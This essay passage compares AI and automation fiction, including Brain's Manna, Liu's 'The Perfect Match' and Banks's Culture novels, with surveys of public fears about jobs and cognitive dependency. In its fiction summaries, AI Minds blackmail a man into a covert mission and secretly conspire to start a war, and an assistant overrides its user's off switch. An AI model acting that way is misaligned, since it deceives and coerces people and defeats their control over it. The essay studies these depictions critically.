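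Marshall Brain, an American writer on technology, used a plainer story to make the argument about ownership. *Manna* (2003) begins in a burger restaurant in Cary, North Carolina, where a program called Manna replaces the managers and tells staff through a headset what to do next. It spreads to shops, airports and hospitals. Nobody thinks of it as a robot, because people expected robots to look like the ones in films. Real robots then replace the workers too, and the government puts the unemployed in dormitories made of terrafoam, a cheap fired mud. The narrator, Jacob, gets food and shelter there but cannot leave.

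Two women, Linda and Cynthia, then arrive and tell him that his father once bought him a share in the Australia Project. Its founder sold a billion shares at 1,000 dollars each and used the trillion dollars to buy land, mines and automated factories. Every shareholder now gets 1,000 credits a week without having to earn them. Credits measure the resources a person uses. A home costs between 100 and 500 credits, and an outfit costs 6. Linda blames American misery on concentrated ownership. If a small group owns all the resources, she argues, "everyone else is at their mercy".

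People in Australia use their freedom in more varied ways than in most utopias. Brain compares life there to a prepaid cruise. Some residents fish or lie by the pool, and many invent things. Designers can submit a garment to the catalogue even if only three people will ever wear it. About half the population, the "Vites", live almost entirely in virtual worlds, and some of them look forward to keeping only their brains, on racks. Jacob finds that creepy. He ends up in a village modelled on colonial Williamsburg, where he builds his own house, grows his own food and makes clay pots. He has recovered these old skills for enjoyment and doesn't need them to live.

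The catch, which Brain seems not to regard as one, is that residents have a computer implanted in the spine, and all signals between brain and body pass through it. Linda assures Jacob that "you are always in control", but she also tells him that robot referees watch everything each person senses and does. If somebody seems about to hit another person, a referee can cut the brain off from the muscles and move the body itself. The referees enforce rules that the residents make. When Jacob asks what would stop someone from taking over the system and creating an army of zombies, Linda says that she is no engineer, but that the system has a stricter moral code than most humans. That is little reassurance, because Williamson's humanoids also had a strict moral code.

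*Manna* makes a persuasive case that the same robots can feed people in a locked dormitory or supply them with whatever they like, and that the robots' abilities do not decide which. Brain's comparison is less clean than he makes it look, since Australia also has more cooperation, faster invention and a constitution of nine principles that every newcomer must sign. Equality there also includes only shareholders. Jacob gets out of terrafoam because his father had 2,000 dollars to spare at the right time. He gives his second share to his roommate, and the two of them leave the others behind.

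### Wants that may not be one's own

The American writer Ken Liu published *The Perfect Match* in the magazine Lightspeed in 2012. Sai, a young paralegal, has an assistant called Tilly on his phone and in cameras around his flat. Tilly picks the music that wakes him, talks him out of making coffee and into buying a smoothie with a coupon, and chooses the women he dates. His neighbour Jenny, who hides from cameras behind ski goggles, shouts at him that Tilly "tells you what to think". He dismisses her as a freak. That evening, on a date with a woman who shares all his tastes, he is slightly bored. During a pause, Tilly suggests a Japanese dessert. Sai notices a craving for something sweet and cannot tell whether Tilly detected it or caused it.

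In the stories about lost ability, the loss can be tested by checking whether Aub's colleagues can multiply. Sai has no such test for whether Tilly predicts his wishes or creates them. A correct prediction saves him effort, while a created wish means he has lost something, but he would feel equally satisfied either way. His only evidence would be what he wants when Tilly is off, and Centillion, the company, has made that hard to find out. When he switches Tilly off at night, a built-in override switches it on again by morning. Centillion also sells advertising, so its interests can differ from Sai's without his noticing.

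Jenny shows Sai a part of town that has become run-down. Some users preferred neighbours of their own race, so Centillion ranked property listings to suit them. Segregation grew, though no single user chose it. Jenny recruits Sai to plant a virus that will corrupt Centillion's data, and the company catches them. Its founder, Christian Rinn, asks Sai for his mother's phone number, and Sai does not know it. "We made machines to help us think," Rinn tells him, "and now the machines think for us." He argues that nobody can present information neutrally, that people cannot go back to living without such systems, and that any company replacing his would be worse. Then he offers Sai and Jenny jobs improving Tilly.

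Rinn's first point is sound, because any search engine has to put something at the top, but that does not mean the ranking has to serve advertisers or that the off switch should not work. Liu does not make Jenny a reliable guide either. She moved in next door to use Sai, so he has let two parties steer him. At the end, Sai turns down Tilly's offers of hot cider and a book, asks to wake to "My Way", and tells Tilly to turn off, but a red light keeps blinking in the dark. Asked in Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight* whether people should welcome algorithms that decide for them, Liu replied that it depends on one's perspective.

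Yennie Jun (2026), in *Are we offloading too much of our thinking to AI?*, finds the story unexpectedly accurate about the present. She retells a friend's meeting at a startup event with a man who recorded all his conversations and said he let an AI model do all of his thinking because it was smarter than he was. One man's account can't show how common this is. Jun asks a narrower and more useful question about who makes the final decision on things that matter to a person.

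### The Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote the fullest hopeful version in his Culture novels, which ran from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). Elon Musk, who likes the novels, named SpaceX's landing platforms after their starships. Banks told the scholar Jude Roberts that he first imagined the Culture in the 1970s. Banks (1994) begins his guide to it, *A Few Notes on the Culture*, by pointing out that the Culture does not exist. A friend posted the guide on the internet in August 1994.

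The Culture is a loose federation of about thirty trillion people, descended from several humanlike species and spread through the galaxy. Most live on Orbitals, enormous rings that orbit stars. AI systems called Minds run the Orbitals and the larger ships. Drones, which are AIs of roughly human intelligence, also count as people.

Banks bases the politics on the setting. An army can surround a rebellious town, but a ship or habitat in space can move away and has to be nearly self-sufficient. Its rulers could destroy it, but they would then lose whatever it produced. He concluded that life in space would mean "socialism within, anarchy without": the people on board would learn to share because they depend on one another to stay alive, and states and corporations would lose control over them.

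In the Culture, machines too simple to be conscious do the factory work, so the society exploits neither people nor AIs, and human labour resembles a hobby. Energy and materials are practically unlimited, so there is no need to ration goods with money. The narrator of Banks's story "A Gift from the Culture" remembers an old saying from home that "money is a sign of poverty". Theft makes little sense because anybody can have a copy of an object, and possessions have only sentimental value.

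There are no laws either. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he does not kill again. Anyone may call a vote on anything, and everyone affected, human or machine, may take part. A supervising AI usually carries out the decision, with humans taking turns as liaison officers. Banks adds a rule that the people who most want power should get the least of it.

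People can leave the Culture, whereas for Forster's Vashti exile means death. The freedom to leave limits what the majority can do to anyone. Individuals who want wealth or rank can go and live in a civilisation that offers them. They lose the Culture's technology, and its diplomatic service, Contact, watches to make sure they don't arrive with too great an advantage over the locals. Whole habitats have left too. When the Culture voted to go to war with the Idirans, millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals declared themselves neutral, and many never came back.

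Banks also thought about how such a society would find out that it was going wrong. People in the Culture can change sex over about a year, so if life is better for one sex, its numbers will grow until somebody does something about it. They can also produce drugs in their own glands at will, so if most of them spend their lives intoxicated, that is a sign that something is wrong with reality. Forster's people get used to every fault, but in the Culture the ways people adjust would show that there is a problem. This would help only if somebody acted on it, and Banks writes that "one would hope" they would.

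The weak point in this arrangement is that the votes and the right to leave depend on the continuing goodwill of the Minds, which no human could overrule. A Mind could run everything without asking anyone. Banks writes that humans on a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", though even the most arrogant ships' Minds "at least pretend to listen". The AIs behave well because of how earlier AIs designed them. They want to live, to experience and to understand, and they find the universe more interesting with people in it. The few that turn out badly may choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile. Banks assumes this goodwill, and whether real AIs would have it is a separate question.

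The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (2009) says that the Minds "govern the worlds" where people live. The essay also suggests that the Culture may give readers grounds to criticize it, and the novels support this. Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Culture's enemies because he prefers "boring, old-fashioned, biological life" to machines. Although Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) reads the book as gradually undermining his prejudice, Banks still chose to introduce his utopia through somebody who hated it.

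In *The Player of Games* (1988), Jernau Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, has everything he wants and is bored. A drone tempts him to cheat and then blackmails him into a mission for Special Circumstances, Contact's covert operations branch. He travels to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler by a tournament, and learns late that the Minds have been using him to bring the empire down. The empire's subjects are probably better off as a result, but Gurgeh never had an honest choice, even though he comes from a society where supposedly nobody forces anyone to do anything. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds goes further and secretly conspires to start a war. Other Minds expose the conspiracy, which no human could have done.

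Interference in other societies can also end in disaster. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture has tried to weaken a caste system on another world and set off a civil war that killed billions. Contact exists partly because comfort is not enough for the Culture's own people. Banks writes in the essay that people hate to feel useless, and that Contact's good works let everyone else feel "vicariously useful", which is an uncomfortable reason to intervene in another society's politics. In *Why the Culture Wins*, Heath (2017) recalls a friend who explained the Culture by comparing it to the street dogs of Thailand, where dogs of any breed have descendants that all look the same after a couple of generations. Banks describes the opposite intention in his essay, saying that Contact helps other civilisations to develop in their own way.

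*Look to Windward* also contains Banks's best answer to Vonnegut. A composer, Ziller, asks the Mind that runs an Orbital whether it could write a symphony that people would take for his. It could, so he asks what the point of his own work is. The Mind describes climbers who struggle up a mountain for days and find that people who flew there are having a picnic at the top. The climbers could have flown too, but they wanted to climb.

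That works for making music and climbing mountains, which people value for their own sake. It helps less with tasks that matter because of their results, such as deciding whether to go to war. In *Consider Phlebas*, the Minds consult a few dozen people, out of trillions, whose hunches are good enough to be useful. Everyone else has given up running things, and most of them don't miss it. They have not become stupid, since they can study, vote and argue for three or four centuries, and Banks insists that education in the Culture never ends.

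| Work | Who commands the machines? | What do people stop doing? | Can they leave? | Can they recover the skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" | A committee in name; in practice nobody | Moving, meeting, repairing, observing for themselves | Only with a permit at first; exile is meant to kill | Kuno trains his body; exiles on the surface may start again |
| "Twilight" | Nobody | Being curious | They have no wish to | No; a machine may become curious instead |
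| "The Feeling of Power" | Government and army | Arithmetic | Asimov leaves this open | Yes, and the army takes it over |
| *WALL-E* | An autopilot obeying an old company order | Walking, farming, looking around | Only after they defeat the autopilot | Yes, with robots' help |
| "With Folded Hands" | Nobody; Sledge fixed the rule for good | Anything with a risk in it | No; the humanoids spread from planet to planet | They still have it and may not use it |
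| *Player Piano* | Managers, engineers and their computer | Useful work | Only into the army or public works, for most men | They never lost it; they rebuild the machines |
| "The Midas Plague" | A government that rations leisure from consumption | Most work, until they rise in rank | By rising in rank | Work is a privilege of the rich |
| *Dune* | Before the revolt, other people | Thinking for themselves, before the revolt | By revolt | Yes, through long training for a few |
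| *Manna*, United States | The wealthy | All paid work | Only with a share in Australia | It would not get them a job |
| *Manna*, Australia | Shareholders make the rules; robots enforce them | Necessary work, and sometimes moving their own bodies | They travel freely; Brain shows nobody emigrating | Yes, as a pastime |
| "The Perfect Match" | Centillion | Choosing, remembering | Hardly; Tilly switches itself back on | Sai begins to, under observation |
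| The Culture | The Minds, guided by votes | Necessary work and government | Yes, without the technology | Most skills, yes; running a starship, no |

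## What people say they expect and fear

Pollsters usually ask about jobs, skills, illness and trust rather than the plots of science fiction, so readers have to match the answers to the stories themselves. *Scary Robots*, a 2019 study by Cave and Dihal of Cambridge University and Coughlan of the BBC, is an exception. They described their four hopes and four fears to a representative sample of about a thousand people in the UK and asked how excited or concerned each one made them. Only two of the eight descriptions produced more excitement than concern: AI making life easier and AI extending life. Stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots.

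Hardly any of those people could have used anything like a modern chatbot, so they formed their opinions without much experience. Later surveys separate over-reliance on AI from job loss, and both are common worries.

### Jobs first, then thinking

*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of Americans, with 51,993 respondents aged 16 and over. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, commissioned the survey, and the polling firm YouGov carried it out online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Sixty-four percent of respondents were worried about job loss, the most common fear in every state. The next most common fears were cognitive dependency (56 percent), which Anthropic explains as AI leaving people unable to think for themselves, and misinformation (52 percent).

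More people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue", as Skynet does. Even so, at least a quarter of respondents had some worry about each of the 20 harms on the list.

These percentages count very mild worry the same as severe worry. Respondents marked the harms that concerned them personally and rated each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point, starting with "somewhat worried".

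The gap between parties can look wider when a poll counts only people with strong concerns. In Anthropic's poll, 67 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans worried about job loss. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports a September 2026 poll, run with *The Economist*, in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". Opinion may have shifted in the ten months between the two polls, and "risks" covers more than jobs. But Anthropic also found that where Americans differed, they differed mostly in how strongly they felt.

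Anthropic measured hopes differently, by having respondents choose their top three from a list of 17. Forty-eight percent chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, 36 percent helping people with disabilities, and 23 percent making life easier in general. A chart caption in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* also lists automating tedious tasks at 23 percent.

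The 64 percent who fear losing work and the 23 percent who hope for an easier life can't be compared directly, because people could mark as many fears as they liked but only three of 17 hopes. If everyone had picked three hopes at random, each would have received about 18 percent. The 23 percent also leaves out anyone who badly wants an easier life but wants three other things more.

Among their hopes for AI, Americans put medicine well ahead of leisure, and they put therapy and relief from loneliness last. The British respondents in 2019 also liked the ideas of longer life and ease. Domin's paradise in *R.U.R.* is much closer to the wish for ease than to the wish for longer life.

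Anthropic sells AI, and its staff chose which hopes and harms to list, which is a reason to be careful with the survey's wording. But the company did publish some unflattering results. Only 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed.

The fear of dependency seems to be mostly about the future, and people who already rely on AI tend to worry about it less. Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not worry.

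This could mean that regular users have learned they can rely on AI without harm, as they rely on a calculator, or that they have got used to it, as Forster's Vashti did, and no longer notice any harm. Answers to the question about disruption don't show which is true, because losing a convenient tool would disrupt the day of even someone whose thinking is unimpaired, and people whose skills have faded may not know it until they need them.

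People who use AI every day at work are also less worried. Forty-six percent of them feared dependency and 54 percent feared job loss, compared with 62 and 70 percent of those who never use it at work. Anthropic suggests that experience may teach people to work alongside AI or may show them its limits. It could also be that people who dislike AI avoid using it. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

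### The same fears in people's own words

In December 2025 Anthropic also asked people about AI without giving them a list to choose from. *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, all within one week. Anthropic ran the whole study itself, using a version of Claude to conduct the interviews in 70 languages and other Claude-based programs to sort the answers into categories. The interviewer asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they wanted or valued.

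The most common concern was that AI is unreliable, for instance because it makes up citations. This came up in 26.7 percent of the answers about concerns, though novelists have mostly neglected it. Jobs and the economy came up in 22.3 percent, loss of human autonomy in 21.9 percent, and cognitive atrophy (losing skills or the habit of thinking through over-reliance) in 16.3 percent. Only 6.7 percent mentioned existential risk, a category that included uncontrollable or superintelligent AI as well as extinction.

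The two figures for the share of people who fear for their ability to think, 56 percent and 16 percent, can both be right because they measure different things. People given a list see worries they would not have thought of, and can easily mark one more. People asked an open question mention only what comes to mind during the conversation, and they raised 2.3 concerns on average. The wording also differed, since being "unable to think for themselves" is related to losing a skill but is a separate complaint.

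The samples also differed. The interviewees had all chosen to use Claude and to be interviewed about it, and 67 percent of them were positive about AI overall. Most lived outside the United States, but geography explains little of the gap over jobs, because even in North America only 24.6 percent of interviewees raised jobs and the economy.

The percentages in Anthropic's analysis depend on how its researchers counted. When asked about their concerns, 26.7 percent of people mentioned unreliability, but 37 percent substantively discussed it and how it gets in the way of good decisions at some point in the same interviews. The ranking of these fears should therefore carry more weight than their exact size. Under both methods, concerns about jobs rank above concerns about thinking, which rank above concerns about rogue or uncontrollable AI.

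Of the interviewees who worried about cognitive atrophy, 46 percent had already seen it first-hand, in themselves or in others. A South Korean who had earned excellent grades with AI's help admitted, "I just memorized what AI gave me". An Israeli lawyer who reviews contracts with AI asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?"

Teachers and academics were among those who reported atrophy most. Of teachers, 24 percent had noticed signs of it, presumably in their students, compared with 16 percent of students and 4 percent of tradespeople. Yet tradespeople were nearly as likely as students to say that AI had helped them learn. Anthropic's explanation is that people learn well with AI when they want to learn, and use it as a shortcut when an institution requires them to learn. That is plausible, but these are impressions rather than measurements, and teachers may notice more atrophy because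 their job includes looking out for students who have not done the work. Controlled experiments are a better way to test whether AI affects skill.

Asked what they would want from AI if they had a magic wand, people gave surprisingly modest answers. The largest group, 18.8 percent, wanted above all to do their jobs better by leaving the routine parts to AI. For 11.1 percent, the main hope was to spend less time on work and chores and more on family, hobbies or rest, and for 9.7 percent it was financial independence. Another 9.4 percent wanted AI to solve large problems such as disease or poverty. An entrepreneur in Honduras came closest to the abundance stories, imagining "relaxing while my AI gets the work done".

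These categories depended partly on how far Claude, the interviewer, pressed people. Many first mentioned productivity and talked about cooking with their mother or collecting a child from daycare only after Claude asked what being more productive would make possible. Each person could also be counted under only one main hope but any number of concerns, so the 11.1 percent is a low estimate of how many people would like more free time.

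Anthropic's researchers concluded that people's hopes came down to a few basic desires, whereas their concerns were "more varied and concrete". This resembles the imagination gap. The concerns were more varied partly because the coding allowed several per person. The difference in detail is harder to explain, although the interview question may have contributed. The interviewer asked people about hopes for themselves, and few people would answer that by describing an economy.

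### Bad for people, good for me

In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, 53 percent of US adults said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 16 percent said it would improve it. When Pew asked chatbot users about their own creativity in February 2026, 43 percent said chatbots helped it and 22 percent said chatbots hurt it (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

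Some of this reversal comes from who answered. Pew put the first question to everybody and the second only to chatbot users, who made up 49 percent of the 5,119 adults in the February survey. People who expect a chatbot to dull their minds are less likely to use one. The first question was also about the future of society, while the second was about what chatbots do for the user now.

But people are still more pessimistic about society than about themselves when the same group answers both questions for the same period. All 5,119 adults said what effect they expected AI to have on society and on themselves over the next 20 years. For society, 40 percent expected a negative effect and 16 percent a positive one. For themselves, 31 percent expected a negative effect and 23 percent a positive one.

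In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described a similar pattern, the third-person effect, in which people tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves. If that is happening here, some respondents are too worried about society or too confident about themselves, and the surveys can't show which. Users may also mistake an improvement in their work for an improvement in their own ability. Someone who writes a livelier speech with a chatbot's help has reason to feel creative, but would have to write the next one alone to find out whether their own ability had changed.

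Most people may also be right on both counts. If a chatbot gives millions of users similar ideas, each user might gain ideas while society loses variety. And people who are confident in their own habits may reasonably worry about children who haven't formed any yet. Robert Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, about the wider pattern. In his summary, he describes a public that is willing to use AI for daily chores but persistently concerned about what it will do to society, fearing that it will degrade core human abilities and that nobody can really control it.

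Concern has grown as more people have tried the technology. In June 2026, 52 percent of US adults told Pew that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows that among people aged 18 to 29, the share who were more concerned rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 25 to 11 percent. Young adults are also much more likely than older people to use chatbots. So familiarity with AI has not reassured the population as a whole, although the heaviest users in Anthropic's survey were the calmest.

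Few Americans now think first of fictional machines when they hear "AI". In a February 2026 survey that asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots and 8 percent named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001*. These answers don't show whether fiction still influences what people expect of chatbots.

### The public and the people who build AI

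Pollsters can ask people fairly directly whether they expect AI to overtake humans, as it does in some of the stories. In August 2026 Anthropic asked US adults and its own staff when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39 percent of the adults and 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of the discovery by 2030. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

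Anthropic paid for both halves of the study. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, describes how they differed. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the results to match the US population. The 1,334 staff answered an internal poll, and their results were not weighted. The adults could also say they did not know. Between 12 and 21 percent did so on each question, and the researchers excluded those answers. The true share of all adults who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is therefore probably nearer a third. It may also be rising, since it reached 44 percent on the same basis when Morning Consult asked again in September.

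The gap was just as wide over people's own jobs. More than half of Anthropic's staff expected that AI could do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, on average, the staff thought AI could do 75 percent of their work, while US workers thought it could do 28 percent of theirs.

Anthropic's economists then converted these opinions into growth rates by entering each person's answers into a model from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In the model, AI automates a growing share of mental work, raises productivity and pushes some workers to look for other occupations. The median US adult's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4 percent in 2030. The median staff member's answers implied growth of 17.1 percent, a rate at which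 the economy would double in about four and a half years.

The 5.4 percent is a model's calculation from people's beliefs about matters such as what AI can do, how quickly firms will adopt it and how much time it saves, rather than a forecast people gave themselves. Another model would produce a different number from the same beliefs. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to the difference between the groups. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said that a task takes them a quarter of the usual time or less with AI, compared with 59 percent of the staff. Such differences add up when the model applies them to a whole economy.

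Anthropic's staff may be better informed than the public, because they build the systems and use them all day. But they chose to join a company founded on the idea that AI will become extremely powerful, many do work that AI is especially good at, and they stand to gain if the company succeeds. Their answers are good evidence of what AI does at Anthropic, but weaker evidence of what it does in hospitals or on building sites.

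Forecasters outside the companies have been more cautious, at least about a broader milestone. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 2047. The institute, a non-profit that has received large grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

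These dates are consistent with the 91 percent. A machine might make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be a mediocre negotiator, but the panel's milestone requires it to excel at everything done mainly with the mind, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to.

Among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. In the model behind the growth rates, unemployment also rises as AI does more of the work. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that in the model's most extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work by 2030, output is 32 percent larger than it would be without AI, and unemployment is close to 12 percent.

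The news site Axios and the polling firm CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 US adults between 1 and 26 October 2026. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they, too, thought AI would make the economy grow but would not add jobs. Their overall feeling about AI stood at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes similar expectations of higher productivity and some pain for workers, with particular worry about younger generations. In a separate analysis of its user interviews, Anthropic found that people early in their careers were much more likely than senior workers to be concerned about displacement.

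That is roughly the world of *Player Piano*, and it would have puzzled Domin, who thought that cheap goods would settle the matter.

### The answers beside the stories

| Story | What people told pollsters | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking: machines out-think people | 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher and colleagues) | Prediction; "don't know" left out for the public |
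| Overtaking: machines escape control | 6.7% of Claude users raise existential risk (Anthropic); Americans worry about AI "going rogue" less often than about misuse (Anthropic) | Open answer; list of harms |
| Outsourcing: people lose the ability to think | 56% of Americans worry about cognitive dependency (Anthropic); 16.3% of Claude users raise cognitive atrophy (Anthropic); 53% of US adults expect worse creative thinking (Pew, June 2025) | List of harms; open answer; prediction about society |
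| Outsourcing: people lose the right to decide | 21.9% of Claude users raise loss of autonomy (Anthropic) | Open answer |
| Abundance as a hope | 23% of Americans put an easier life among their top three hopes (Anthropic); 11.1% of Claude users want time freedom most (Anthropic) | Three choices from 17; one main hope each |
| Abundance without a place for people | 64% of Americans worry about job loss (Anthropic); 22.3% of Claude users raise jobs and the economy, and 11.7% raise lost meaning or creativity (Anthropic) | List of harms; open answer |

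The matches are rough. "Loss of autonomy" included both machines that decide without oversight, as in "The Evitable Conflict", and people who become passive, as in *WALL-E*. Many people who expect a Nobel-level discovery would welcome it, so the first row records a prediction and is weak evidence of fear. And people who worry about jobs may not be imagining a world of plenty. They may expect a cheap machine to replace them and leave them poor, as happens to Jacob in the American half of *Manna*.

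No row in the table covers Marshall Brain's question about who owns the machines, but people's views on it are fairly clear. Asked what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, 47 percent of Anthropic's American respondents put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, and 44 percent put safety ahead of growth. Seventy-one percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20 percent trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. Independent experts were the most trusted of the groups listed, at 43 percent.

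## Whether fiction shapes what people expect

Someone who answers a question about AI with "Terminator" may have learned to fear AI from the film, or may be using the film to describe a fear that came from somewhere else. Opinion polls can't separate the two because they record what people fear, not how they came to fear it. Researchers have also tried long interviews, which are good at showing how people use stories to think, and surveys that compare science fiction viewers with everyone else, which can show whether their opinions differ. Only an experiment that randomly assigns who gets the story can show that it changed people's opinions, and the experiments on AI and robots have either been small or used something much shorter than a story.

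### What people can imagine and what they expect

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering or worked in IT. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, regardless of likelihood, and separately asked what the student thought would really happen. Separating these questions is the most useful feature of the design, because a person can describe a robot war in detail and still be sure that it will never happen.

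The students easily imagined bad futures, and many thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third used a title as shorthand and trusted the interviewer to fill in the rest, including one whose entire answer was "Like the Matrix!" Another described a world in flames, a civil war between humans and robots, and survivors living in smaller civilisations, then added that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know.

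Students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. One student said that healthcare and education would be better and every country would be safer. The most common theme by far was that life would be easier, and the details came from products already on sale, such as robot vacuum cleaners and voice-controlled lights. Very few students mentioned hopeful fiction, and one of the titles they named was *Her*, in which the AIs eventually leave the humans.

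Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap. They attribute it to the stories available, because films provide plots, characters and turning points for a disaster but hardly any for a success.

The interviews document the gap well but don't establish its cause. One student suggested that films are negative because a world where everyone is happy has less drama, and the same might be true of conversation. A catastrophe can be a single event, whereas a good society depends on many arrangements that all have to work. The students might have found it just as hard to describe a good future for schools or cities, but the researchers didn't ask them to.

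One student counted a world of plenty among the bad futures. She imagined robots and AI doing everything, leaving people no longer useful. She said people need to feel they are doing something, "not sitting at home all day like in WALL-E". She mentioned the idleness of the film's passengers but not their lost skills, so her worry is closer to *Player Piano* than to "The Machine Stops".

The students expected a less extreme future than the films show. Only two of the 60 called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it completely unrealistic. The usual view was that it greatly exaggerates real problems. Several students saw real problems of control, dependence and autonomy in the robot wars, and expected milder versions of them. They typically put the extreme versions 100 to 200 years away. That looks more like a way of setting the subject aside than a forecast, since expert forecasters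 expect AI to outperform top professionals much sooner.

A danger can seem less serious because it resembles a film. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research, recounts media scholar Jenny Kitzinger's argument that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, blaming films for the public's fear of a technology so that nobody has to answer it. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study by Chubb and colleagues, experts complained that popular stories distract people from AI's current abilities and problems. Stories may well do that, but a risk that appears in films can still be real.

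Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said. Mentioning a film is weak evidence of influence, since people can use famous titles to describe ideas they might have had without them. But these answers do mean that people who never watch science fiction still absorb some of it, which is a problem for any study that compares viewers with non-viewers.

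Using AI changed where the students got their ideas about it. In the first round, many had used nothing more advanced than Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas. In the second, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Students in the first round often assumed that AI would not make real art for the foreseeable future, but that assumption had largely disappeared by the second. Some students thought ChatGPT showed that the films exaggerated, while others thought it proved the films partly right. The two rounds involved different people, and news coverage had also changed, so the students' own use of AI may not explain the whole difference.

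### Viewers and non-viewers

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues found no significant link between how often US adults watched science fiction and how much they supported AI in March 2020, or how their support had changed by that autumn. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 adults in March and 1,205 of the same people again in the autumn. They measured support by combining answers about developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, and they adjusted the results for age, education, politics and similar factors.

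Viewing did predict which images came to mind. When Brewer and colleagues asked people for the first thing they thought of, 11 percent mentioned a fictional AI, most often Skynet or the Terminator, and frequent viewers did so more than others. Yet frequent viewers were no more likely to describe AI as a danger, and people who mentioned a fictional AI supported the technology about as much as anyone else. The Budapest students also had the images without the matching beliefs.

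About another 29 percent mentioned robots. In Pew's February 2026 survey, only 8 percent named robots or science fiction. Pew asked for a type of AI, which encourages people to name products, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the drop is large and is consistent with what the students said about chatbots displacing films.

Brewer and colleagues found that science fiction viewers supported AI more only if they also followed technology news, though later articles have cited the study as evidence about viewers in general. Among people who followed technology news regularly, the model predicted a support score of 2.89 for regular science fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who seldom or never watched. Among people who ignored technology news, viewing made almost no difference. News coverage of AI was mostly favourable in 2020, so it may have led fans to take fiction's helpful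 machines more seriously than its murderous ones. Talking about technology was linked to lower support among fans, with a predicted score of 1.77 for those who often did and 2.65 for those who never did. These gaps look large because they compare people at the extremes. Adding all such combinations to the model explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in support.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* and also found that viewing habits mattered little. People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that it could take over the world. Answers differed more between people who thought that films, television and games portray AI realistically and people who did not. The percentages below come from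 the paper's counts and exclude people without a clear opinion.

| Belief | Among people who find AI on screen realistic | Among people who find it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| I could feel affection for an AI | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |

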